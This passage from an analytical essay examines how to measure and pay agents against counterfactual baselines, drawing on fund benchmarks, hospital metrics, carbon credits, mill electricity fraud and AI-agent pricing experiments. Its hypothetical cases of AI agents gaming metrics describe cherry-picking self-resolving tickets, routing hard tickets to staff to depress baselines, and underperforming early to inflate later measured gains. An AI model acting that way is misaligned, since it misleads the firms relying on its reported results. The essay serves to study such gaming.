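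Deposits may work better for AI developers than for fund managers. A skilled investor who puts up a deposit gives up the high return she could have earned on that money. The developer of a good support agent can't use the agent to invest, so it gives up only what the deposit could have earned elsewhere. If that amount is small, a $5 million fee could attract the developer even with a $20 million deposit, while an imitator with a one-in-three chance of forfeiting the deposit would expect to lose money. But good agents sometimes fail too, and a small developer may not have $20 million.

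### A score that fair bets can't improve

Foster and Young contrast pay, which managers can always game, with measures of performance, some of which they can't. The best-known such measure comes from Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-Proof Performance Measures*:

score = 1 / [(1 − ρ) × Δt] × ln{average over all periods of [(1 + fund return) / (1 + risk-free return)]^(1 − ρ)}

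Δt is the length of each period in years, and ρ measures how much investors dislike risk. The evaluator sets ρ so that someone without special information would be content to hold the benchmark. The score can be read as the safe return, above the risk-free rate, that such an investor would consider as good as the fund's actual record. With ρ = 3 and yearly returns measured relative to the risk-free rate, three ten-year records score as follows:

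| Record | Average return | Score |
|---|---|---|
| +3% every year | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| +11.1% every year | 11.1% | 10.5% |
| +11.1% in nine years, −50% in one | 5.0% | −6.1% |

The third fund has a higher average return than the first but a much worse score, because the formula penalises a large loss far more heavily than it rewards several moderate gains. Maillard (2017) notes in *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk* that managers generally manipulate the usual measures by taking risks that don't show up in the variance of returns, such as selling insurance against crashes. A manager can also improve a Sharpe ratio (average excess return divided by its standard deviation) by cutting risk after a lucky start. The newer measure resists this as well, because each period enters the average separately and an early success doesn't change the reward for later risk-taking.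 A manager without information can't expect to raise the score by departing from the benchmark.

This also explains why a measure can work when a fee does not. A total loss in a single year makes the score minus infinity but only reduces that year's fee to zero.

But the score depends on reported returns. A gambler whose fund hasn't collapsed yet scores 10.5%, the same as a brilliant manager. If the manager of the third fund left out the bad year, the score would rise from −6.1% to 10.5%. On average, the measure removes the manager's incentive to gamble, but it can't reveal losses that haven't happened or that nobody has recorded. Applying it to an AI agent would also require putting a money value on every result, including an angry customer or a data leak.

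### Rewarding gains instead of outcomes

Agents can also do well by choosing easy cases. After New York published hospitals' surgical death rates, hospitals had a reason to operate on healthier patients, and severely ill patients ended up much worse off, according to a study by Dranove and colleagues. Wang, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Operationalizing Counterfactual Metrics*, used this example to work out what a regulator should reward instead. Suppose a hospital can choose among three groups of 100 patients:

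| Patients | Survive without surgery | Survive with surgery | Gain from surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 98 | 96 | −2 |
| Moderately ill | 80 | 90 | +10 |
| Severely ill | 30 | 60 | +30 |

If the regulator rewards the survival rate of patients who have surgery, the hospital does best by operating only on the mildly ill, and two more people die than if it had closed. If the regulator rewards the average gain per operation, the hospital operates only on the severely ill and saves 30 lives. To save the other ten as well, the regulator has to reward the total gain:

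reward = sum over treated cases of (actual outcome − estimated outcome without treatment)

Each term is an estimate of the hospital's contribution to one case. Wang and colleagues prove that a hospital maximising this reward will make the best choices, provided the estimates are right on average and the regulator has all the patient information the hospital uses to choose patients. Ranking hospitals by their totals favours large ones, so Wang and colleagues recommend weighting the results to a common mix of patients before comparing hospitals.

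The regulator only needs to predict what happens without treatment, which it might do from the records of untreated patients elsewhere. Using patients the hospital itself turned away is riskier, because the hospital could influence the estimate by choosing whom to reject.

Adjusting for a correct average can still overstate an agent's contribution if the agent knows more about the cases than the principal does. Suppose half of all password problems go away without help, and a support agent can tell from a customer's activity which ones will. The firm knows only the average, so it credits the agent with half a resolution for every password ticket it closes. The agent can take only the tickets that would have resolved themselves and earn half a credit for each one while contributing nothing.

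Wang and colleagues estimated how serious this could be by fitting models to real medical data and simulating a provider that maximised its reward. In data on 300 cases of colic in horses, rewarding total gains achieved the full possible benefit of surgery when the regulator knew everything the vet knew, and about two-thirds of it when the regulator knew nothing about individual horses. Rewarding average gains achieved about 5%, and rewarding survival achieved almost nothing. In data from a large stroke trial, where the drug helped few patients, outcomes were worse under a regulator without patient information than if nobody had received the drug. Adding each patient's age and sex to the regulator's baseline made the result worse, so a more detailed baseline isn't always better if the agent can still exploit what it leaves out.

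A principal could ask the agent which details matter, since the agent probably knows. *Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents* examines when an agent would answer. In its model, the agent can't lie about a measure once the principal knows about it, but it can avoid mentioning the measure. An agent gains by revealing measures that identify the hardest tasks, because it can then charge more for them, and by concealing measures that identify the easiest. So a developer of support agents would gladly explain that billing disputes take longer, but not that many password problems go away without help.

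### Making the agent reveal its prospects

A developer often knows much better than its customer whether its agent is any good. In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022) proposed contracts that use this knowledge. The principal offers a menu of payments that depend on the results of a future trial, and the agent decides whether to pay for the trial and which payment to choose. The contracts are meant to discourage agents with poor prospects from taking part.

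Drug approval shows why an ordinary statistical test may not achieve this. Suppose a trial costs $10 million, approval is worth $1 billion, and a useless drug passes 5% of the time. A company that tests a useless drug then receives $50 million on average, five times the cost of the trial. *Truthful and Admissible Principal--Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) credits Tetenov with the remedy of basing the test's strictness on these amounts. In this example, the regulator would have to cut the false-pass rate to 1% to remove the expected profit.

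Bates and colleagues allow the reward to vary with the strength of the evidence. Their central condition is that

expected reward / cost of the trial ≤ 1, whenever the proposal is no good

Statisticians call a quantity that satisfies this condition an *e-value*. For example, a developer might stake $1,000 on ten purchases, claiming that its agent beats a competent buyer more than half the time. Each win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and each loss halves it. If the agent wins half the time, the stake stays at $1,000 on average, since 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, and the developer has no reason to enter. If it wins 70% of the time, the stake grows by an average of 20% per purchase, to about $6,200 after ten.

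In *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), the menu also reveals how confident the agent is. Suppose a firm offers developers two trials:

| Trial | Entry fee | Prize | Good agent passes | Bad agent passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | $120,000 | $200,000 | 95% | 20% |
| Strict | $20,000 | $100,000 | 80% | 2% |

A developer that cares only about average profit will choose the lenient trial if it thinks its agent has more than an 86% chance of being good, and the strict one if it thinks the chance is between 23% and 86%. Below 23%, it will choose neither. The choice tells the firm roughly what the developer believes, without the firm having to trust anything the developer says, and the agents that developers are less sure of face the stricter test.

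These contracts work only if the agent can't influence the trial data except by doing the task well. The firm also needs to know what a competent buyer would have paid to decide whether the agent beat one. The better payments in this literature all use a baseline that the agent doesn't control, such as the lazy neighbour's find or the survival of untreated patients. A good contract can discourage weak agents from applying and make a useful baseline more powerful, but the firm still needs that baseline.

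### Paying only for results

Under *outcome-based pricing*, a customer pays for an AI agent only when it achieves a defined result. *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that 23% of companies in a 2026 survey of AI product builders used this pricing, up from 18% six months earlier. The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reports that OpenAI has begun to let some major customers pay only when its AI completes tasks such as handling support requests.

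Customer support is the most developed market, and vendors there bill for different things. Intercom, now named Fin after its support agent, charges $0.99 per resolution. It counts a problem as resolved if the customer doesn't reply within 24 hours of receiving an answer, but cancels the charge if the customer comes back. Zendesk waits 72 hours and bills only for resolutions that an AI model has confirmed. Salesforce launched its Agentforce agent in 2024 at $2 per conversation, whatever the result. It is now starting to charge by outcome too, and in June 2026 it agreed to buy Fin for about $3.6 billion.

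| Billing rule | Customer silently gives up | Problem would have resolved anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Fin: 24 hours of silence after an answer | Billed | Billed |
| Zendesk: resolution confirmed by an AI model | Billed if the model wrongly confirms it | Billed |
| Salesforce in 2024: any conversation | Billed | Billed |

Velasco (2026) points out in *Pricing por resultado en IA* that Fin's rule charges the same for a satisfied customer as for a fed-up one who closes the window. The vendor gets $0.99 if a frustrated customer leaves but nothing if the agent passes her to a person who can help, so the vendor could gain by making staff harder to reach. Zendesk's check should catch some of these cases, but it may miss many others, as the AI judges in Advani's tests did.

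The informativeness principle supports the longer wait, because some customers with unsolved problems come back on the second or third day, and a 24-hour rule excludes that evidence. A short survey might provide more evidence, as long as the vendor doesn't choose who receives it.

None of the three rules subtracts problems that would have gone away without the agent. Suppose a firm has 1,000 conversations in a month and Fin bills for 650 of them, in line with the average resolution rate of about 65% that Fin's maker reports. If 100 of those customers gave up and another 250 would have found the answer on a help page, the agent added 300 resolutions. The firm paid $643.50, or $2.15 per added resolution.

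That may still be a bargain. Fin's chief executive, Eoghan McCabe, puts the full cost of a resolution by a human at $26. Even if that figure is several times too high, the firm should probably keep using an agent. The missing subtraction matters more when the firm chooses between agents. A rival that billed for only 500 conversations at the same price but added 400 resolutions would cost $1.24 per added resolution, yet it would look worse on the figure that vendors advertise.

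Vendors have good reasons to keep the billing unit simple. A firm can check a list of billed conversations against the transcripts, but nobody can tell from a single transcript what would have happened without the agent. To estimate that, the firm would need an average from comparable customers who didn't get the agent, and that average would change for reasons the vendor can't control. If the firm improved its help pages, more customers would solve their own problems and the vendor would earn less for the same work.

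Simple outcome pricing also gives vendors a strong reason to improve their agents, because the vendor bears the cost of failed conversations. Rike and Buchanan describe an agent that handles 10,000 conversations a month at a cost of $0.10 each. When its resolution rate falls from 40% to 25%, the vendor's gross profit halves, from $2,960 to $1,475. Intercom expected to lose money at first, at a cost of $1.21 for each resolution it sold for $0.99. Its resolution rate then rose from about 35% to 65%, and its chief AI officer attributed only a couple of percentage points of the rise to better underlying models. The company's own engineering may well explain most of the rest, but the rate counts silent customers as resolved, so it doesn't measure how many more problems the agent solved.

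Decagon, another vendor of support agents, says that the vast majority of its customers choose the even simpler option of paying per conversation. This spares them the effort of agreeing on what counts as a resolution and makes their bills easy to predict. A firm that pays per conversation or per resolution can still estimate how many problems would have gone away without the agent, and it will need that estimate to decide whether to renew the contract or switch to a rival.

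## Baselines set by a rule or an outside body

A principal that can't rely on its agent to set a baseline can get one from a rule or an outside body. American regulators have tried this with mutual funds, a carbon-credit certifier with forest projects, and an electricity grid operator with factories. In each case the agent lost only some of its control over the comparison.

Five questions make the definition of an independent baseline exact enough to apply:

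1. Who chooses the baseline? If the purchasing agent does, it can pick the $1,000 list price over the $790 that a competent buyer would have paid.
2. When does that party fix it? Anyone who chooses after seeing the result can pick a comparison to suit it.
3. Who holds the data and does the calculation? A firm may insist on a comparison with sellers' quotes, but an agent that collects the quotes decides which sellers to ask.
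4. Who pays for it? A price researcher hired by the agent's developer may lose the contract if the savings turn out to be small.
5. Can the agent's conduct move it? If the baseline is last month's average price, the agent can raise it by overpaying for a month.

A baseline is fully independent only if the agent and its developer have no part in any of this, but even a fully independent baseline can be inaccurate. For example, a price picked at random before the purchase would pass all five tests and be useless for judging the agent.

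### The overall market as a compulsory benchmark

In October 2022, the SEC restricted which index a mutual fund can use as its main comparison. The SEC's *Tailored Shareholder Reports for Mutual Funds and Exchange-Traded Funds* (2022) requires the index to represent the overall applicable market for domestic or international shares or bonds. Since July 24, 2024, funds' annual reports have had to show how $10,000 would have grown over ten years in the fund and in such an index.

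Indices of small companies, or of "growth" or "value" shares, no longer qualify. A fund that buys only healthcare companies has to show an index of the whole US share market, though it may add a healthcare index. The SEC also kept a ban on indices from a provider affiliated with the fund, unless the index is widely recognised and used, because an affiliate could manipulate the index in the fund's favour.

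The SEC turned down a request to publish a list of permitted indices because the available indices change over time. A fund company can therefore still choose among several indices of the US market after seeing how each has performed. But it has less to gain from choosing, because these indices hold mostly the same large companies. The fund pays the index provider a licence fee, but a provider that sells one index to many funds has little reason to alter it to favour any of them. No ordinary fund can move the whole market, either.

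The SEC wanted investors to see what they would have earned by simply buying the market. It also relied on an experiment in which investors reacted mainly to whether the fund had beaten the index shown, regardless of how broad that index was. They found a fund much less attractive when the only index shown had beaten it. In the fund experiment by Eulenberg and Frey described earlier, however, people invested no less when the index had beaten the fund, so the size of this effect is uncertain. But if investors react to whether a fund beat its index and pay little attention to which index was chosen, a company allowed to show only a narrow index would have good reason to look for one its fund had beaten.

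The Investment Company Institute (ICI), the funds' trade association, objects that the whole market is often irrelevant to a fund that buys only energy or technology shares. Many broad indices also leave out some kinds of investment, such as commodities or high-yield debt. ICI's *What the Tailored Shareholder Report Rules Get Right—and What They Miss* reports a survey of fund groups that manage 79% of the industry's assets. More than 90% of the groups, with over 2,000 funds among them, had adopted new broad indices just to comply, while keeping their old ones. ICI says this wasted licence fees and added confusion. It also means that the rule had a real effect, since those funds' previous main indices apparently didn't cover the overall market.

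ICI is right about relevance, though it has an interest in the outcome. Sensoy and others criticised funds for naming an index that didn't match their style, and the SEC now requires every specialised fund to name such an index. The mismatch makes a manager's lead much harder to detect. Suppose a manager beats an index of energy shares by 1 point a year on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The expected t-statistic reaches 2 after 36 years. Suppose also that energy shares match the market on average, but the yearly gap between them has a standard deviation of 15 points. If that gap is independent of the manager's lead over the energy index, the manager's lead over the whole market has a standard deviation of about 15.3 points, and the expected t-statistic reaches 2 after about 940 years.

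The whole-market index still helps investors decide whether to own an energy fund at all. Judging how well the manager picks energy shares requires the energy index, which the fund company still chooses. The SEC has therefore made the first comparison more independent, but the second better reveals skill. A regulator could go further and assign the narrow index too, for example by choosing the one with the lowest active share against the fund's published holdings, so that a manager could change the index only by changing what the fund owns.

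Even "overall market" leaves room for judgement. SEC staff, in *Tailored Shareholder Reports Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), allow a fund that holds one state's municipal bonds to use a national municipal bond index, because the bonds' tax exemption sets them apart from other bonds. Staff also accept indices of emerging markets, or of Asia without Japan, for funds that invest there. These exceptions are sensible, since comparing tax-free bonds with taxable ones would mislead investors. But each one makes the benchmark more relevant by making it slightly less independent, and someone has to decide how far the exceptions should go.

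### Freezing past benchmarks

Mullally and Rossi proposed on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that regulators bar funds from changing their benchmarks retroactively. A fund would have to compare its past returns with the indices it named when it earned those returns. It could still switch to any index, but only for future years.

This would remove the retrospective gain they had measured, because the low past returns of a newly added index would no longer enter the record. A company could still switch to an index it expects to be easy to beat, but it would have to forecast that index's returns, which is much harder than looking up the last ten years.

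A freeze does not fix a poor first choice of index. A fund that starts with an easy index can keep it, and a company can close a fund with a bad record and open another with no record. A freeze also slows honest corrections. If a small-company fund has wrongly named an index of large companies and corrects this, a year later nine of the ten years in its record will still show the wrong comparison. The record may also become hard to follow, because the funds that changed indices did so 2.27 times on average in thirteen years. Showing the new index as a second line, clearly marked as a later choice, would help with corrections but bring back some of the temptation to switch.

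A strict freeze would also conflict with the SEC's rule, which required the 2,000 funds that adopted new broad indices to show their past returns against an index they hadn't named when they earned those returns. An exception for changes that a regulator imposes seems reasonable, since the fund doesn't decide when they happen. The freeze would probably help most with the optional narrow indices, which companies can still choose freely.

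A purchasing agent's benchmark has to be set before each purchase, because afterwards the agent knows the price it paid. If there are five independent benchmarks and the agent has an even chance of beating each, it can report a saving on 97% of its purchases by choosing the benchmark afterwards, but on only 50% by choosing beforehand.

### Credits for forests left standing

The sale of forest carbon credits depends entirely on a counterfactual. A developer protects a forest that people would otherwise have cleared, and sells credits for the carbon dioxide that this keeps out of the air, often to companies that want to offset their own emissions. Leaving out various deductions,

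credits = (hectares expected to be cleared − hectares actually cleared) × carbon per hectare

For years, developers of REDD projects (reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation) calculated their own baselines from past deforestation in a "reference area". The rules limited which areas they could use, but developers still managed to "gerrymander" the boundaries, according to *The ICVCM endorsement of project REDD* by Calyx Global, a firm that rates carbon credits. A developer who drew the boundary around land that loggers had recently cleared could get a high baseline even if nobody was threatening the project's own forest.

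West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work*, evaluated 26 project sites in six countries after the fact using synthetic controls, a method that combines several comparison areas into one that resembles the project before it began. Deforestation in the combined area after the project began serves as the counterfactual. Most of the projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and the others had reduced it by much less than claimed.

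Suppose a developer predicts that 1,000 hectares would be cleared without its project, and people clear 400. The developer sells credits for the other 600. If the comparison area implies that only 450 hectares would have been cleared without the project, then the project saved 50 hectares, and 92% of the credits correspond to no avoided clearing.

Third World Network reports that Verra, the certifier that had approved many such projects, questioned the study's method but accepted that there was room for improvement. Verra could well be right about individual projects. No mixture of other forests reproduces a given one exactly, and if a developer picks a forest that a new road is about to open up, the comparison will understate what the project achieved. But such errors don't easily explain why most projects in the sample claimed too much, which earned developers more money. Kontoleon, one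 of the researchers, told AFP (2023) that the market was "essentially unregulated" and gave developers "perverse incentives" to generate huge numbers of credits.

Honest developers suffer as well. Julia Jones and Simon Lewis, scientists who weren't involved in the study, warned that companies may stop buying credits if they expect to be accused of greenwashing, according to Mongabay's *REDD projects falling far short of claimed carbon cuts, study finds* (2023). That would cut off money for projects that do protect forests.

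In November 2023, Verra published a new method, VM0048, and took over setting the baselines. Outside data providers map the risk of deforestation across a jurisdiction, such as a Brazilian state. Verra then divides the jurisdiction's expected deforestation among all its forests according to risk, and each project gets the share that falls on its land. The shares can't add up to more than the jurisdiction's total, whereas under the old rules, ten developers in a state that was likely to lose 10,000 hectares could each have predicted a loss of 2,000 on their own land.

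Calyx Global's *VM0048 after two years* (2026) estimates that 15 established projects in Brazil could issue, on average, about 40% fewer credits under the new method than under their old baselines. Almost half could lose 50% or more, some could lose 90%, and a few could gain slightly. These are forecasts, because no credits had yet been issued under the new method in April 2026. Calyx Global also finds that Verra's maps agree closely with its own assessments. However, the two use many of the same variables and could share the same errors.

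Verra now sets only the baseline, one of the three numbers in the formula. Developers still monitor the actual forest loss and choose the figures for carbon per hectare. Suppose the baseline is correctly set at 1,000 hectares and people clear 600, so 400 are saved. If the developer records only 500 hectares cleared and uses a carbon figure that is 20% too high, it gets credits for the equivalent of 600 hectares saved (500 × 1.2), which is 50% more than it should.

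The baseline can also be too high even when nobody tries to inflate it. Verra uses the average deforestation of the past ten years. If a state's losses have fallen steadily over that period from 10,000 hectares a year to 5,500, the average is 7,750, but the trend points to 5,000 next year. A project that did nothing would then earn credits for about a third of its baseline. Verra assumes that few jurisdictions have such a trend, though Calyx Global notes that parts of the Amazon do. Verra now resets baselines every six years instead of every ten, so it will correct the error sooner.

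Developers also know more about their forests than the maps show. The maps account for roads, rivers and towns, but may show a well-guarded reserve at the edge of a cleared area as being in as much danger as the unguarded forest next to it. A developer who enrols the reserve gets a generous baseline. The support agent exploited the same kind of gap when it picked out the password problems that would resolve themselves. An independent baseline doesn't prevent this, because the developer still chooses which forest to enrol.

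Timing was also a weakness. A project doesn't have to use the new maps until they have been available for six months, and some developers asked for verification early enough to avoid them. Five projects in Peru and four in the Brazilian states of Amazonas, Acre and Rondônia had verifications pending in April, and Calyx Global expected only three of the nine to use the new maps. Some of the developers may simply have been unable to wait for the only body that could supply the baselines. Fastmarkets' *Verra delays crucial VM0048 baselines* reports that the maps fell behind schedule in 2025, when none of the 13 that Verra had planned was final, and that developers were frustrated.

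It isn't clear who pays for the maps, and this matters. If a certifier earns a fee on every credit, it gains from high baselines just as the developers do, though it also has a reputation to lose. Verra's new method has lowered its baselines, which would reduce its fee income. This is some evidence that concern for its reputation outweighs the fees at the moment.

### Paper mills that raised their own baselines

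A baseline can follow a published formula and use accurate data, and the agent can still move it. In the 2000s, the company that runs New England's power grid, ISO New England, paid large electricity users to cut their consumption on weekdays, when demand is high:

payment = (baseline use − metered use) × price of electricity

The grid operator set the formula for the baseline. The baseline started as the customer's average use for each hour of the day over the first five business days after approval. The operator then updated it daily with new meter readings, leaving out any day on which it had accepted the customer's offer to cut use.

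Lincoln Paper and Tissue, a mill in Maine, made some of its own electricity and normally drew about 16 megawatts (MW) from the grid. According to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016), the mill turned its generator down by 3 MW shortly before 7 a.m. on each of the five baseline days in July 2007 and bought the missing power from the grid. It turned the generator up again just after 6 p.m., when measurement ended. This cost about $10,000 and gave the mill a baseline of around 19 MW. From August it ran as usual, and each day it seemed to be saving 3 MW.

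Daily updates to the baseline should have exposed this within weeks, but Lincoln offered to cut its use on almost every working day, nearly always at the minimum price of $50 per megawatt-hour. Market prices were higher, so the operator accepted nearly every offer and left those days out of the average. FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) explains that a customer could keep its initial baseline indefinitely this way. Lincoln's baseline fell only from 19.39 to 17.73 MW in about six months. It fell on the few occasions when an offer failed, mostly because the mill had missed the deadline.

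New England's electricity customers paid $445,901 for these reductions. Lincoln received $379,016 of that, about 38 times what it had spent on raising the baseline. In the settlement, the mill admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied that they amounted to fraud. It accepted a $5 million penalty but was bankrupt and unlikely to pay in full. FERC's staff reached similar conclusions about another Maine mill, Rumford Paper, where customers had paid $3.34 million for reductions that FERC says never occurred. Rumford also settled, without admitting or denying the allegations (JD Supra, *FERC Orders Civil Penalties and Disgorgement for Manipulation*). It agreed to return its $2.84 million in profits and pay a $10 million penalty, but it was also bankrupt, and FERC accepted about $3.04 million in total, according to Troutman Energy Report's *Rumford Paper Company Settles Market Manipulation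 Investigation* (2013).

This baseline did well on most tests of independence. The grid operator chose the formula in advance, the readings came from a meter, and the mills didn't pay for any of it. It failed only because the mills controlled their own behaviour during the five days used to set it. Freezing the baseline then made things worse because it preserved a false number. Mullally and Rossi's freeze doesn't have this weakness, since a fund can't change the past returns of a stock index.

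The operator had a good reason to leave out the days with accepted offers. Suppose an honest mill normally uses 19 MW and really does cut to 16 MW every weekday. If those days counted, its baseline would fall to 16 MW, and it would soon earn nothing for a real reduction. An average of recent behaviour therefore penalizes customers for improving if it includes those days, and lets customers keep a false baseline if it doesn't. As a compromise, the operator raised the minimum offer to $121 in February 2008, so that it would accept fewer offers and update baselines more often. It didn't accept another offer from Lincoln after that.

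Data that the mill had no reason to manipulate would have worked better. The simplest would be meter readings from before the mill heard about the programme. Lincoln's own readings for those five days would also have been enough. The mill used about as much electricity by night as by day, but its grid purchases jumped by 3 MW just before 7 a.m. and fell back at 6 p.m., so comparing the hours that counted with the rest would have revealed the difference.

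A firm that measures a new AI agent against a trial period could have the same problem. If the agent decides which tickets to handle and which to send to staff, and the firm uses the staff's success rate that month as the baseline, the agent can lower the baseline by sending staff the hard tickets. The agent doesn't need to intend this. If its developer trains it to maximise measured improvement, it may learn to do badly at first because a poor start increases the improvement measured later.

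### Outside assessment of AI agents

Several outside groups test AI agents, but their tests aren't designed to give a user a baseline. Epoch AI grades models on its own staff's work, and Smyth and colleagues checked reports against transcripts. Arena compares models, but its scores average the votes of many strangers on all kinds of requests. None of these tests estimates what a particular firm would otherwise have paid for its printer, or how many of its support tickets would have resolved themselves.

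Auditors, trade bodies and consumer organisations could all play a larger part. For the purchasing agent, the five questions might come out as follows:

| | Auditor checks the developer's savings report | Trade body publishes standard prices | Consumer organisation surveys sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the baseline | Developer | Trade body | Consumer organisation |
| When they fix it | After the purchase, unless a contract names it | Before the purchase | Before the purchase, or in the same week |
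| Who computes it | Developer; the auditor checks | Trade body, from members' figures | Consumer organisation |
| Who pays | Developer | Members, perhaps including developers | Subscribers |
| Can the agent move it | Yes, by choosing what to report | Only with other members | Hardly, unless agents do much of the buying |

An ordinary audit would be the least useful of these. An auditor who checked "18% saved" against the list price would find the arithmetic correct and approve the claim. The auditor would need the authority to reject the list price as a baseline, and even then its independence would be doubtful if the developer could respond by hiring someone else.

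A trade body sets the standard repair times that Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe. A single garage can't change them, but garages as a group would gain from generous ones. Agent developers who jointly set a standard price for printers would be in the same position.

A consumer organisation has less reason to flatter anyone, and it can do research that no single buyer would pay for. If 1,000 firms buy the same printer and each could save up to $30, one hour of research could save them up to $30,000 in total. Like the SEC, the organisation would still have to choose between a broad benchmark and a relevant one. An index of all office equipment would be hard to manipulate but of little use in judging the purchase of one printer. A price for each model, including delivery and warranty, would be far more useful, but an agent that decides which model to buy can choose one that will make it look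 good.

Such a survey could also lose its independence as agents become common. Suppose the organisation publishes the average price that buyers paid, and one agent makes a share *s* of all the purchases. If the agent overpays, it raises the average too, so

measured overpayment = (1 − s) × true overpayment

An agent with 40% of the market that overpays by $30 will seem to overpay by only $18 when compared with a market average that includes its own purchases. The organisation can correct this by leaving out the agent's purchases and those of any other agent that runs on the same model, since it may make the same mistakes. To do that, the organisation has to know who made each purchase, and sellers or developers may not want to share that information.

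Standard products suit this approach best. Thousands of people buy the same printer, so outsiders can observe the price and share the cost of collecting it. Few people commission the same software project or legal brief, so an outside body would have hardly anything to compare each one with.

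## Baselines made by rerunning the task or withholding the agent

A firm whose job is too unusual to have a published price can still make its own comparison. It can have a second agent do the same job, or it can withhold the agent from some randomly chosen jobs and see how they turn out. Rerunning suits work that can be repeated without causing problems, such as analysing a dataset, while withholding the agent suits jobs that arrive in large numbers, such as support tickets.

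### An office market run four times

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees traded their belongings through AI agents in an experiment called Project Deal. Each employee got a budget of $100 and spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without asking anyone for approval. In the one market whose deals people carried out, the agents agreed to 186 sales worth just over $4,000.

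Anthropic ran three more copies of the market at the same time, using the same interviews. In two of the four markets, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Someone selling a popular snowboard was as likely to get one model as the other, so each model's results could serve as a baseline for the other's.

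For the same item, an Opus agent got an average of $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences are 13% and 12% of the mean price of $20.05, which is a fairer comparison than the median because the differences are also averages. They are about a fifth of the median price of $12, which is lower than the mean because some expensive items pulled the mean up. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. One seller's broken bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

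The employees barely noticed a difference between Opus's deals and Haiku's. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that a deal was fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results.

This is weaker evidence than it looks that the employees didn't notice the difference. With 28 people, at least 20 had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant. If 61% of all users would prefer it, as 17 of these 28 did, a survey of this size would find a significant preference only about one time in six. The employees also ranked the markets by everything they had bought and sold, so someone could sensibly prefer the Haiku market because she got a lamp she loved, even if she paid $3 too much for it.

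The sample was small, and the participants were all Anthropic employees who had volunteered. Each person was randomly assigned a model, but the deals that went through weren't a random sample. Anthropic acknowledges that the price differences may be too large if Opus was better at finding good opportunities. A narrower comparison of 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other found an even larger advantage for Opus, $3.64. Because no group of employees bargained for themselves, the experiment can help someone choose between two agents but can't show whether to use one at all.

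In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices sent agents to trade books for them, and Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again mattered more than the instructions. Running that many trials averages out much of the luck in any one negotiation, which Project Deal could not do with only two mixed markets.

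Reruns can also miss a problem that all the agents share, as Project Swap shows. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, when guessing would get 50%. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about people's tastes, not because they traded badly. It could measure how much the agents were missing because the employees had also ranked the books themselves. Comparing two agents that had read the same short chat wouldn't have revealed the problem, since both would have lacked the same information.

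### Baselines built by a second AI model

In the heating study described earlier, an agent reported that its simple model had beaten a neural network that had barely learned anything. A second agent told to build the best possible rival would have provided a fairer test. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how well an AI model can do this job. They reversed the roles by having the AI model build a simpler rival to a complicated published method.

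They collected 36 prediction tasks from papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals, each of which had introduced a deep learning model. Claude Opus 5 received the data and wrote a program, which could run for 30 minutes without a graphics processor and couldn't use pretrained models. It had five separate attempts at each task and never saw the test answers. Ellington and colleagues scored each attempt by how much of the published improvement it recovered:

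simple baseline strength = (new baseline's score − trivial score) / (published model's score − trivial score)

The trivial score is the score from, for example, always giving the most common answer. In a task about finding certain sites on proteins, the trivial score is 0.5 and the published model scored 0.95, so a simple model that scored 0.905 would have a strength of 90%.

The median strength across the 36 tasks was 95.5%, and on 12 tasks the new baseline matched or beat the published model. The mean was lower, at 85.7%, because the baselines did badly on a few tasks, including six with a strength under 50%. In 23 of the 180 attempts, the program crashed without producing usable predictions. Counting those attempts as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% and leaves the median unchanged.

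On a typical task, half an hour of computing recovered nearly all of the published model's improvement over a trivial guess. The published models may still be much more accurate, because when the trivial predictor is terrible, a baseline can have a high strength and still be far less accurate than the published model. In one chemistry task, the trivial predictor's error was 11.2 and the published model's was 0.254. A baseline with an error of 0.8 would have a strength of 95%, though its error would be more than three times the published model's.

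The baselines weren't always very simple, either. Ellington and colleagues asked for a "reasonable" baseline and relied on the time limit and the lack of pretrained models to keep it modest, but nearly a third of the successful programs used a neural network library.

A larger concern is that the documentation for most tasks gave the model the published score it had to beat. The model couldn't check its predictions against the test answers, so it couldn't keep trying until it matched that score. But the score could still affect how much work it did, and in two longer runs it used published scores to estimate its own. When Ellington and colleagues withheld the documentation in a separate test of nine tasks, the median strength was 88%.

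Only four of those nine tasks were among the original 36, so the two medians aren't directly comparable. On three of the four, withholding the documentation made little difference. On the fourth, strength fell from 101% to 15%, because the documentation had also advised fitting a separate model for each subject and direction of movement. On that task, at least, good advice about the method probably mattered more than knowing the score.

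A firm can use the same approach whenever an agent claims to have improved a forecast or an analysis. It should give the second model the same data and useful background but not the first agent's result. The rerun costs little, and a longer one may not help much. In the nine-task set, mean strength was 88% with one 30-minute attempt and 96% with five hours, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the longer runs also had the documentation.

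### An opponent that follows a script

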